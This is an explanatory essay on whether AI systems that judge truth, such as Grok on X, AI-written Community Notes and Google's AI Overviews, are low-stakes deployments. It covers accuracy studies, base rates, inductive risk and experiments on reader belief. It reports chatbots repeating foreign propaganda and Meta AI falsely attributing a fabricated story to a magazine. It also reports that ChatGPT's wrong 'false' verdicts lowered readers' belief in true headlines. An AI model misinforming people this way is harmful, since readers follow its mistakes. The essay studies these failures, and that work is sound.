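# Are AI systems that judge truth low-stakes deployments?

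## What these systems do, and the case for calling them low-stakes

Very large numbers of people now use AI systems to judge whether claims are true. On the social network X, for example, someone who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?" and Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into X, posts a public answer below. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026 and found that the median response time was 59 seconds. Indicator, a publication on online deception, reported that "is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X. By one count, users sent Grok and its rival Perplexity more than 1.5 million fact-checking requests between February and September 2025.

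Grok is a large language model (LLM), which learns from text and generates answers. Its reply usually contains a verdict, a judgement that a claim is true, false, mixed or undecidable. Wack and Warren had Grok's answers for 24,439 posts. Grok called 40% of these posts true, 38% false and 20% mixed, and declined to judge the other 2%. Three in ten answers named a source or gave a link, and most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches. A system becomes an arbiter when many people use its verdicts to settle what is true.

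### How verdicts reach people

Grok replies when a user asks it to, much as a chatbot does in a private conversation, except that other people can read the exchange. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and found that 80% of requests were replies inside existing threads. About 18% of requests asked Grok to verify something, and 37% asked for information more generally.

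People scrolling through posts can also see labels they never requested. Meta's *Community Notes* describes software that searches Meta's platforms for posts identical or nearly identical to one that already has a note. The software prompts contributors to judge whether the note belongs on those posts too, and their answers help determine whether it appears there.

AI-written notes combine machine and human judgement. In Community Notes, X lets volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. An algorithm shows a note to everyone only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to submit notes, which human volunteers rate in the same way.

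AI's share of displayed Community Notes has grown quickly. The R Street Institute, a think tank, analysed X's public data in *AI Writers on Community Notes* and found that AI writers produced 13.9% of displayed notes between September 2025 and March 2026. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) reported in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that by June a single AI writer, built by X's own engineers, accounted for 52%. DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing* that six accounts run by X accounted for 55% in September.

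Summaries above search results have a far larger audience. Google's Gemini models write AI Overviews, which appear at the top of many results pages. Google says more than 2.5 billion people use them each month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, up from the 2 billion it reported in its *Q2 earnings call* in July 2025. Someone who searches "does vitamin C prevent colds?" gets a verdict without thinking of the question as a fact-check.

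Some verdicts go to other software, and a person may never see them. X's note writer is a chain of models. Requests for notes, and replies such as "@grok is this true?", help determine which posts enter it. One model predicts which posts could earn a displayed note. Two versions of Grok then research those posts and draft notes, unless a post needs no context or good sources are missing. Other models estimate whether raters will like the draft and compare its sources with screenshots of the post. A final model monitors the ratings and withdraws notes that seem likely to fail. Miller and colleagues report that the widest feed brought in 682,889 posts over four weeks in June 2026. The chain drafted notes on 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981, and raters approved notes on 946. For 88% of the posts with a draft, software made the last decision and no rater saw the draft.

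### Wrong acceptance and wrong rejection

A verdict can be wrong by calling a false claim true or by calling a true claim false. This distinction comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer tells a signal from noise. It applies both to what a system states and to what a reader then believes.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged or believed true** | Correct acceptance | Wrong acceptance |
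| **Judged or believed false** | Wrong rejection | Correct rejection |

Researchers often combine the two error rates into one score called discernment, which is the share of true claims a person believes minus the share of false claims they believe. Someone who believes 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones has a discernment of 50 points. If they grow more suspicious of everything and now believe 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones, their discernment is still 50 points, even though they wrongly reject 40% of true claims instead of 20%. Researchers should therefore report both error rates alongside the score.

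Grok can wrongly accept a false claim or wrongly reject a true one. Community Notes is more likely to cause wrong rejection, because X displays only notes that mark a post as potentially misleading. In Wack and Warren's sample, contributors wrote 2,981 notes vouching for posts, and X showed none of them. The R Street Institute found that AI writers cannot submit such notes. A mistaken note that X displays will therefore tend to make readers reject a true post. Community Notes can cause wrong acceptance only indirectly, for instance when readers take the absence of a note as evidence that a post is accurate.

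### Two senses of "low-stakes"

People who call these uses low-stakes may mean either of two things. (Neither is the legal meaning, under which statutes sort AI systems into risk categories.) The simpler one is that the expected harm is small. For a single verdict, a rough formula is

expected harm = *p* × *n* × *b* × *c*

where *p* is the chance that the verdict is wrong, *n* the number of people it reaches, *b* the share of them whose belief it changes, and *c* the average cost when someone acts on the changed belief. Take a Grok reply with 44 views, the median in the data of Bobek and colleagues. If one reply in ten is wrong, a wrong reply changes one reader's mind in five, and each changed mind costs a dollar, the expected harm is 88 cents. Only the 44 in that sum is a measurement.

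A million such replies would cost $880,000, so whether the stakes are low depends on whether one is asking about a single verdict or the whole deployment. The total also depends on the mean audience, which a few widely read replies can pull far above the median. And multiplying averages works only if the factors are unrelated. A system that errs most during emergencies, when more people are reading and each mistake does more damage, causes more harm than its average error rate would suggest.

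The other sense comes from research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) set out to isolate a part of the problem in which sudden catastrophes play no role. He called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that all that matters is average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system.

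The post also gives a formal version. Suppose a system makes *T* decisions, each of which can matter by at most *ρ*, and developers can train it on the outcome of a decision only after *k* more decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always behaved as intended, on the order of *ρk*√*T* or less. Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the allowed average loss per decision shrinks as *T* grows. With a hundred times as many decisions, the allowed total loss is ten times as large, and the allowed average is a tenth as large. Christiano added that the bound is meaningful only when *ρk*, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

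For verdicts to be low-stakes in this sense, no single verdict may do much damage, and someone must find and fix mistakes before many more verdicts build on them. The second condition is harder to meet, because an error that nobody notices can go uncorrected indefinitely. Christiano acknowledged that feedback on some decisions takes years to arrive, and warned that a world of individually minor decisions could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand."

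A system can pass one test and fail the other. Imagine a county chatbot that tells voters whether rumours about polling hours are true. It is wrong once in a thousand verdicts, each verdict reaches 200 voters, and a wrong one keeps a tenth of them at home. The expected loss is only 0.02 votes per verdict. But an error on the afternoon of election day keeps twenty people from voting, which decides who holds the office if the race is closer than that. Correcting the chatbot the next morning cannot restore those votes. The opposite case is a search summary with an error that costs each of ten million readers one dollar. No single answer matters and engineers fix the error the same afternoon, but the total loss is ten million dollars.

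### Five premises and a comparison

The case for calling truth-judging systems low-stakes rests on five premises: errors are few; people treat verdicts as advice; harm is limited to the claim being judged; errors are scattered and cancel out; and errors can be undone. If the first three hold, expected harm is small, and the last two keep errors from adding up. Defenders can also argue that without these systems people would check claims less well or not at all. The following sections test each premise in turn, then this comparison.

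Accuracy has been improving, at least on simple questions. The startup Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches from SimpleQA, a standard benchmark for factual accuracy, and found the AI summaries accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Some technologists consider the summaries reasonably accurate, according to a New York Times report that the Miami Herald carried. The rate at which notes are displayed is less direct evidence, because raters judge helpfulness and can turn down an accurate note as unnecessary. The R Street Institute found that 18.0% of AI-written notes were displayed, against 8.9% of human ones. That lead may have been temporary, since only about 9% of the notes from X's own AI accounts were displayed in September 2026, by DiResta's count, which includes deleted notes.

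Companies present verdicts as advice. Google prints "AI responses may include mistakes" under its summaries, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* mentions, and X does not remove or penalise a post merely because it has a note. Early use of Grok also did not look much like dependence. In the sample of Bobek and colleagues, 76.8% of users had called on it just once. But the sample misses some repeat requests because it covers only part of Grok's replies, and it dates from the chatbot's first three months in X's threads. Readers may not heed the disclaimers, and the New York Times report mentions a worry that the average person may not know to double-check the summaries.

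The small audience is good evidence for the premise that harm stays contained. The median Grok reply got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, and Bobek and colleagues concluded that its main reader was the person who asked. A mistake in such a reply misinforms a handful of people about one post. But the premise also requires that those people go on to judge other posts just as they would have otherwise, which view counts cannot establish.

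The hope that errors cancel out rests on statistics. Suppose a system judges 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong at random. It will accept about 50 false claims and reject about 50 true ones, so the public becomes neither more gullible nor more suspicious. If different systems' errors are independent, people can also catch errors by consulting several systems. Someone who follows the majority of three such systems, each right 90% of the time, will be right about 97% of the time. Grok's nearly equal numbers of "true" and "false" verdicts are consistent with this argument, since they show no strong tendency to agree or deny. But they don't show whether its errors divide equally between the two directions, or whether it errs on the same claims as other models.

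Some AI mistakes are also easy to fix. A company can upgrade a model for all its users at once, and the software behind X's AI notes checks ratings every minute and deletes poorly rated notes. Slower human checks may also overrule a hasty AI answer. Bobek and colleagues found that for 85.7% of posts that eventually got a helpful note, users had called on Grok before the note appeared. But few posts ever get that second check. In Wack and Warren's main sample of 29,294 posts, 3.3% had a displayed note.

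That same scarcity is the strongest support for the comparative claim. The stakes of using a system depend on what would happen without it, and other systems check only a small share of claims. In Wack and Warren's sample, 84.4% of the questioned posts had no note of any kind, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that crowd-written notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Even a sound correction may never be shown. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) described a viral claim that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press and California's governor disputed the claim, fact-checkers quickly wrote about it, and both humans and AI systems submitted notes,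 but none of the notes got past the raters.

These figures show how rarely institutions check claims. They are weaker evidence of what the person who typed "is this true?" would have done instead, which might have been to search the web, read the other replies, or leave the question open. The Decoder pointed out that Oumi's test also did not examine whether the same users would have got better answers from ordinary search results.

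## How often AI verdicts are wrong, and in which direction

The premise that errors are few looks strongest on simple questions with settled answers. People who call on a bot under a post mostly ask about politics, economics and current events, where the truth is harder to establish. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity. To measure accuracy, they compared the bots' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers.

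Grok's rating matched a fact-checker's 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's did so 57.7% of the time, both significantly less often than the fact-checkers matched one another (64.0%). When the researchers queried versions of Grok through xAI's programming interface, agreement with the fact-checkers rose and no longer differed significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. At least part of the disagreement therefore came from the particular bot that X users used.

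The September 2026 version of the study, retitled *Fact-checking using AI*, makes Grok look better. According to Wack and Warren, three hired professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts for it. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap between these rates is 1.4 points, down from 9.5 in the earlier version. Grok's higher agreement accounts for 3.4 points of that change, and the fact-checkers' lower agreement for 4.7.

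Chance could explain much of this movement. If each post counts as one observation, the margin of error is about 10 points either way with 100 posts and 7 with 188. The larger sample deserves more weight, but it is still too small to show whether Grok is somewhat worse than the professionals or slightly better.

### What counts as wrong when experts disagree

If professionals agree on only six posts in ten, Grok's disagreements with them can't all be Grok's mistakes. A simple model gives a sense of proportion. Suppose every post has one right label out of three (true, false or mixed). Each fact-checker finds it with probability *q*, independently of the others, and misses fall evenly on the two remaining labels. Two fact-checkers agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake, which happens with probability

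*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/2

Setting this equal to 59.3% gives a *q* of about 75%. Even a flawless bot would then agree with a fact-checker only 75% of the time, and Grok's 57.9% would mean it was right about 73% of the time. The February figures would give accuracy rates of 79% for the fact-checkers and 65% for Grok.

The model leaves out two complications with opposite effects. If Grok and the professionals misjudge the same posts, their agreement overstates their accuracy. If some posts have no single right label, part of the disagreement isn't error. Either way, it is hard to conclude from these figures that errors are few.

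Much of the disagreement may concern the middle category, between "true" and "false". Wack and Warren had two people read 100 of Grok's answers and record which verdict Grok had given, without judging whether it was right. The two readers agreed on 84%. Where both had recorded "true" or "false", they agreed 99% of the time, so they differed mostly on whether an answer was clear enough to count as either. A bot and a fact-checker can disagree in the same way about whether an exaggerated statistic makes a post false or mixed, which is a milder failing than calling a fabricated quotation real.

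Community Notes offers some evidence on the direction of errors. Glauser (2026) reported in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that an early version of the Renault study found that the bots judged 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading to be true. Some of these verdicts were wrong, but probably not all. Wack and Warren examined displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true, and found that 37.4% of the notes objected to framing, missing context, outdated information or side details without disputing the central claim. A post can be both accurate and misleading, so Grok and the note may both be right in these cases.

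This comparison cannot detect wrong rejections, because X does not display notes that vouch for a post. Wack and Warren used Perplexity to check a sample of Grok's answers. Among the verdicts it could resolve, Perplexity disputed about 16% of the "true" ones and 20% of the "false" ones. Perplexity makes mistakes too, so these are not error rates, but they are weak evidence that Grok errs in both directions.

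### Looking up an answer and working one out

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, has rated more than 20,000 political claims. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek could reproduce those ratings. The main comparison covered 6,137 claims. For each claim, a model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer "Not Enough Information".

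The researchers scored the models by macro F1. For each label, this combines precision (how often PolitiFact agrees when the model uses the label) with recall (the share of PolitiFact's uses of the label that the model reproduces). Macro F1 is the average over the six labels and ranges from 0 to 1. Standard models working from memory scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, scored only 0.06 higher on average.

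Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that web search greatly improved some models' scores but didn't help others. Search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from a baseline of 0.27 to about 0.77. Google's models scored lower with search than without it, and they almost never gave links. The researchers then gave each model the most relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's own articles. With these summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.90 without web search, and scores across all the models rose by 233% on average.

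DeVerna and colleagues concluded that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information, rather than by their ability to reason about it. But each summary in the database included PolitiFact's verdict, and the search tool placed the matching summary among the top six for 98% of claims, so the models were usually given the answer. Their high scores show that they can find and use an existing fact-check, which is valuable because false claims often recur. The scores are much weaker evidence about claims that nobody has checked yet. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledged that performance on breaking news might be worse.

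The low scores also somewhat understate how accurate AI verdicts are. A model that answered "False" where PolitiFact had said "Mostly False" got no credit. In an earlier test by Hoes and colleagues, which DeVerna and colleagues cite, the much older GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy when the only options were true and false. The 15 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and companies have since released far stronger ones.

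Newer systems still depend on what others have published. Wack told NPR, the American public broadcaster, that in a working paper AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. Publishing a correction does not always solve the problem. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave it misinformation both before and after it published articles on the subject.

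An answer can also go out of date. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive civic questions. But models sometimes presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied throughout it. Testing each question only once would miss day-to-day changes in the answers, and marking them only "true" or "false" might not penalise a failure to say where a rule applies.

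### Tests made of falsehoods

Some of the most favourable recent evidence comes from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote one neutral question ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July 2026 they asked six popular chatbots the 30 questions, and NPR collected search results and AI summaries from the major search engines.

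NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it began with a correct response, analysed the story or its sources accurately, and ended with the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots pointed out that the question's premise was false.

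AI summaries in search did worse. Google's AI Overviews debunked the stories most of the time, Bing's summaries usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR also found that chatbots left a falsehood entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while AI summaries did so more often. The case that AI verdicts improve on ordinary search therefore holds for the chatbots in this test but not for the summaries, which reach the most people.

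Google replied that such queries are rare, and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The first point is fair. NPR and NewsGuard chose the questions to probe a known weakness, so the failure rate can't be taken as the rate for ordinary searches. The second point is weaker when the context comes late. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph, so someone who stopped after the first would have been misinformed.

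NPR asked its questions in English, and results can differ by language. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims favourable to China and found that Mandarin speakers were far more likely than English speakers to encounter the falsehoods.

Because every story in NPR's test was false, a chatbot that answered "false" to everything would have earned a perfect score. The test measures how often chatbots accept false stories, but not how often they reject true ones. Collections of published fact-checks have a milder form of the same problem. Wack and Warren analysed about 118,000 claims checked by 39 organisations, and only 8% had received a "true" verdict. DeVerna and colleagues reduced the imbalance by giving each label equal weight. Tuning a model on false claims alone may raise its score by making it call more claims false, without improving its ability to tell true claims from false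 ones.

Other tests count factual errors instead of verdicts. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) described a study in which Forum AI asked four major chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. That is worrying for anyone relying on the details, but an answer can get a date wrong and still reach the right verdict, so this figure should not be averaged with NPR's three-quarters.

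### Guessing and abstaining

A system can avoid some errors by declining to give a verdict when it has too little evidence. Commercial chatbots have tended to do this less often over time. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots answered every prompt in NewsGuard's 2025 audit. Web search had improved some answers, but NewsGuard found that the chatbots had become more prone to repeating falsehoods during breaking news, when people are most likely to consult them.

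Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. On a Google benchmark, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45% of the questions it had to answer from memory, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. Grok declined to judge only 2% of the posts in Wack and Warren's data. Some of this difference is expected, because the tasks differed and Grok can search the web.

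A single accuracy score is hard to interpret when a system can decline to answer. Suppose one system answers all 100 questions, getting 80 right and 20 wrong. Another answers 60, getting 57 right and 3 wrong, and declines the other 40. The first gives more correct answers, but the second is right 95% of the time when it answers. The first might be better for settling a pub quiz, but the second is probably better for checking whether two medicines are safe together.

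### How the mix of claims changes the meaning of a verdict

Even a system with known and steady error rates can be trustworthy in one setting and useless in another, because the base rate, the share of false claims among all the claims it judges, can differ. Suppose a system is right on 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones. The table shows its results on 1,000 posts.

| | 5% of posts are false | 50% of posts are false |
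|---|---|---|
| False posts called false | 45 | 450 |
| False posts called true | 5 | 50 |
| True posts called true | 855 | 450 |
| True posts called false | 95 | 50 |
| **Share of "false" verdicts that are correct** | **32%** | **90%** |
| **Share of "true" verdicts that are correct** | **99%** | **90%** |

In the feed where 5% of posts are false, the arbiter calls 140 posts false and is right about only 45 of them. True posts are so common there that a 10% error rate on them produces more "false" verdicts than all the real falsehoods do. The general formula, where *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of false claims that the arbiter catches and *r* the share of true claims that it wrongly rejects, is

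share of "false" verdicts that are correct = *sb* / (*sb* + *r*(1 − *b*))

Overall accuracy is 90% in both columns, so it doesn't show the difference between them. It can even mislead, because a program that called every post true would be 95% accurate in the first feed while catching no falsehoods. For 90% of its "false" verdicts in that feed to be correct, the arbiter could wrongly reject only about one true post in 190.

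Requests to Grok probably resemble the second column, because people ask about posts they have reason to doubt. Grok called about as many of those posts true as false. Some of its verdicts are wrong, but if it were right 90% of the time in each direction, the real share of false posts would still be close to half. Software that scans posts nobody has questioned may be closer to the first column. X's note writer tries to select promising posts before drafting notes, and to the extent that this works, it raises the base rate among the posts that remain.

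The 5% example may also be too pessimistic. Many true posts in an ordinary feed, such as a football score or a photograph of someone's lunch, are easy to judge, and an arbiter that wrongly rejects 10% of *doubted* true posts should do better on those. Error rates measured on hard claims or on an evenly balanced benchmark don't carry over unchanged to a whole feed, so one accuracy figure can't be assumed to hold for both doubted posts and a whole feed.

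### How sure a system should be before it calls something false

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain. They must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. He observed that we demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

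The same reasoning sets a bar for verdicts. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is false, L1 the cost of a wrong rejection and L2 the cost of a wrong acceptance. Calling the claim false has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × L1, since the verdict does harm only if the claim is true. Calling it true has an expected cost of *p* × L2. "False" is the cheaper verdict when

*p* > L1 / (L1 + L2)

If rejecting a true claim is as bad as accepting a false one, an arbiter should call a claim false when it is more than 50% sure. Suppose a post warns that a town's tap water is contaminated. If the arbiter rejects a true warning, people may drink the water and fall ill, whereas if it accepts a false one, they buy bottled water for a day. If the first mistake is twenty times as bad, the arbiter should call the warning false only when it is more than 95% sure. For a post that urges diabetics to stop taking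 insulin, wrongly accepting the claim is the worse mistake. If it is twenty times as bad, the arbiter should call the claim false when the probability that it is false exceeds about 5%.

That last result sounds odd, since an honest system shouldn't call a claim false when it is probably true. The formula judges a verdict by its consequences and allows only two options, but the arbiter could also abstain. If abstaining carries a loss of *A*, perhaps because the reader must look elsewhere, the arbiter should abstain whenever both verdicts have a higher expected loss. In the tap-water case, let the loss be 1 for a wrong acceptance, 20 for a wrong rejection and 0.5 for an abstention. The arbiter should then call the warning true if *p*, the probability that the warning is false, is below 50%, call it false if *p* is above 97.5%, and otherwise abstain.

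Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner's argument in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever bears the consequences. An AI system could do this too, and a well-calibrated "70% likely to be false" would let readers apply their own threshold. But Rudner had already argued that settling on a probability is itself a judgement that the evidence is good enough.

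Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000, using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists had to classify ambiguous slides of liver tissue, and a habit of reading borderline slides as malignant or as benign would shift the results before anyone calculated a probability. A system that judges posts involves similar choices, such as which sources to trust and whether to count silence from officials as evidence against a rumour. If its developers have not thought about the consequences of each kind of mistake, they have still set how much evidence the system requires, but by accident.

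Whether the stakes are low depends on the base rate and how bad each kind of mistake is, as well as on the arbiter's accuracy. In the feed where 5% of posts are false, a "false" verdict from the 90% accurate arbiter is correct 32% of the time. That is below even the 50% bar for equally bad mistakes, so the verdict alone would not justify labelling any post. Where half the posts are false, the same verdict is correct 90% of the time, which is good enough for a disputed football statistic but not for the warning about tap water.

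## How a verdict changes belief in the claim it judges

An arbiter's mistake does harm only if someone believes it. The second premise of the low-stakes view is that people treat verdicts as advice, which they weigh against what they know and are free to ignore. In the formula for expected harm, this premise concerns *b*, the share of readers whose belief a verdict changes. The example of the Grok reply assumed that *b* was one in five, but experiments can measure it. They can also test whether readers weigh verdicts at all. If readers do, a wrong verdict should change their beliefs less than a right one.

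### Warning labels from human fact-checkers

Most of the older evidence concerns warning labels, which platforms such as Facebook put on posts that professional fact-checkers have rated false. The warning effect is the fall in belief in a claim when it carries such a label. Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed the research in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* and concluded that labels reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread.

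Warning labels reduce belief in false posts even among people who distrust fact-checkers, which suggests that labels don't work only as advice. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with a total of 14,133 participants. Everyone judged a mixture of true and false posts, and a randomly chosen group saw labels on most of the false ones. According to *Fact-checking works* (2024), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, labels lowered belief in false posts by an average of 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

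Distrust therefore reduced the labels' effect but did not eliminate it. Martel and Rand suggest two explanations, according to the British Psychological Society. People may believe a particular label while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general, or they may worry that sharing a labelled post would harm their reputation. The second explanation can account for why people shared labelled posts less, but not why they believed them less.

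Some experiments find smaller effects. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, a "False" label lowered belief in a post's claims by 0.23 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the label was about as convinced as someone at the 41st percentile of those who didn't. This is a modest change for one reader, but it adds up over a large audience.

A label from a machine might influence people less than one from a person. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed and cites an experiment by Yaqub and colleagues in which fact-checkers' labels deterred people from sharing false stories more than AI labels did. But a chatbot's verdict, unlike a bare label, comes with an explanation.

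### ChatGPT 3.5 as a fact-checker

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested how readers respond to verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5. They showed the same 40 political headlines to 2,159 people chosen to represent the US population. Half of the headlines were true, and half favoured each party. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it.

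Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four conditions. Some saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by humans, and some saw ChatGPT's answer below every headline. The rest could click a button to reveal ChatGPT's answer.

ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers on the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, confirming only three, calling four false and giving uncertain answers on 13. It often replied that an event was possible but that it had no information about the event.

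The AI's answers did not improve participants' discernment. It fell by 4.5 points among people who had to see the answers and by 0.3 points among people who could choose whether to see them, though neither change was statistically significant. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points.

The human fact-checks helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, by 15.6 points, and ChatGPT confirmed hardly any of those. The researchers also told participants when a fact-check came from ChatGPT, but not who had written the human ones. The gap therefore does not mean that readers trust people more than machines.

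For each type of headline, DeVerna and colleagues then compared the control group with the people who had to see ChatGPT's answers. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false fell by 12.75 points. Belief in the two false headlines for which it gave an uncertain answer rose by 9.12 points. Weighted by the number of headlines, these two effects account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop in discernment.

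The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so these changes can be attributed to ChatGPT's answers. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 7 to 19 points for the first effect and about 2 to 16 for the second. They also rest on six headlines, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

A fall of 12.75 points means that a wrong "false" verdict kept about one reader in eight from believing a true headline. Using one in eight instead of one in five in the earlier example lowers the expected harm of a typical Grok reply from 88 cents to 55. On this evidence, most readers do not change their minds, but enough do that we cannot assume disclaimers make a mistake harmless.

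Among participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers, those who looked were 29 percentage points more likely than those who didn't to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. Participants may have been more curious about headlines they already found plausible, so this difference doesn't show that reading a correct verdict made them believe the falsehood. About half opened the answers for most headlines and the other half opened only a few, so the comparison is also partly between different kinds of people. The randomised comparison found no significant increase in belief in these headlines.

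ChatGPT 3.5 could not look up recent news. A current model with web search would confirm many more true headlines, so the finding that ChatGPT's verdicts didn't improve readers' discernment is probably out of date. The finding that readers followed the model's mistakes is about people, so better models don't make it obsolete.

### Newer systems and partisan readers

Later experiments with better models had more favourable results. In a preregistered experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies.

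*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports studies in which 705 Americans discussed political headlines with chatbots that ran on GPT 5.1 and could search the web. Each participant rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, before and after discussing each one. The chatbots judged between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the study, the bot and whether the headline was true. The table shows the average change in trust.

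| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, participants' trust in it fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called it true. When a chatbot wrongly called a false headline true, trust rose only a third to a half as much as it fell after a correct verdict. Participants already trusted false headlines less, so their trust had more room to rise. The small increase therefore suggests that they resisted some of these wrong verdicts. They showed much less resistance when a chatbot wrongly rejected a true headline.

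This study did not randomise which headlines the chatbots got wrong. The chatbots erred on headlines that were difficult for them to judge, and people's beliefs about those headlines may also have been easier or harder to change. No group rated the headlines a second time without using a chatbot, so some of the change may come from being asked twice.

An arbiter can also change readers' beliefs by abstaining. When a chatbot called a true headline "unverifiable", trust in the headline fell by 0.63 points in the first study but rose by 0.19 in the second. For false headlines, trust fell in both studies, by 0.49 and 0.66 points. DeVerna and colleagues, by contrast, had found that ChatGPT's uncertainty raised belief in false headlines. This may be because readers judge an uncertain answer against the other answers they have seen, and ChatGPT had called most of the false headlines false.

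He and colleagues built two chatbots, one that drew on left-leaning news outlets and one on right-leaning ones, and instructed each to express the matching political outlook. Most participants noticed the difference, but it had little effect on how much they followed a verdict. The main exception was that when a true headline was politically distant from the reader, confirmation from a politically distant chatbot raised trust in it less than confirmation from a moderate one.

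Politics had more influence on which chatbot people picked. When He and colleagues let participants choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64% of conservatives the right-leaning one. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks on X were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity.

A well-known name can also divide readers. In Renault and colleagues' experiment, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them, but naming Perplexity had no such effect. The chatbots that He and colleagues built had no public reputation, which may explain why the chatbots' politics mattered so little. But AI checks can influence people whom other checks do not. The LSE USAPP blog's *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) describes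 an experiment that compared several kinds of fact-check on 1,450 Republicans, using misinformation from other Republicans.

### Whether the effects last

Defenders of the low-stakes view can reply that a small change in belief hardly matters if it soon wears off. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, tested whether such a change lasts, using three invented news stories mixed with 12 true ones. Participants saw a warning before each invented headline, alongside it, or only after they had rated the story.

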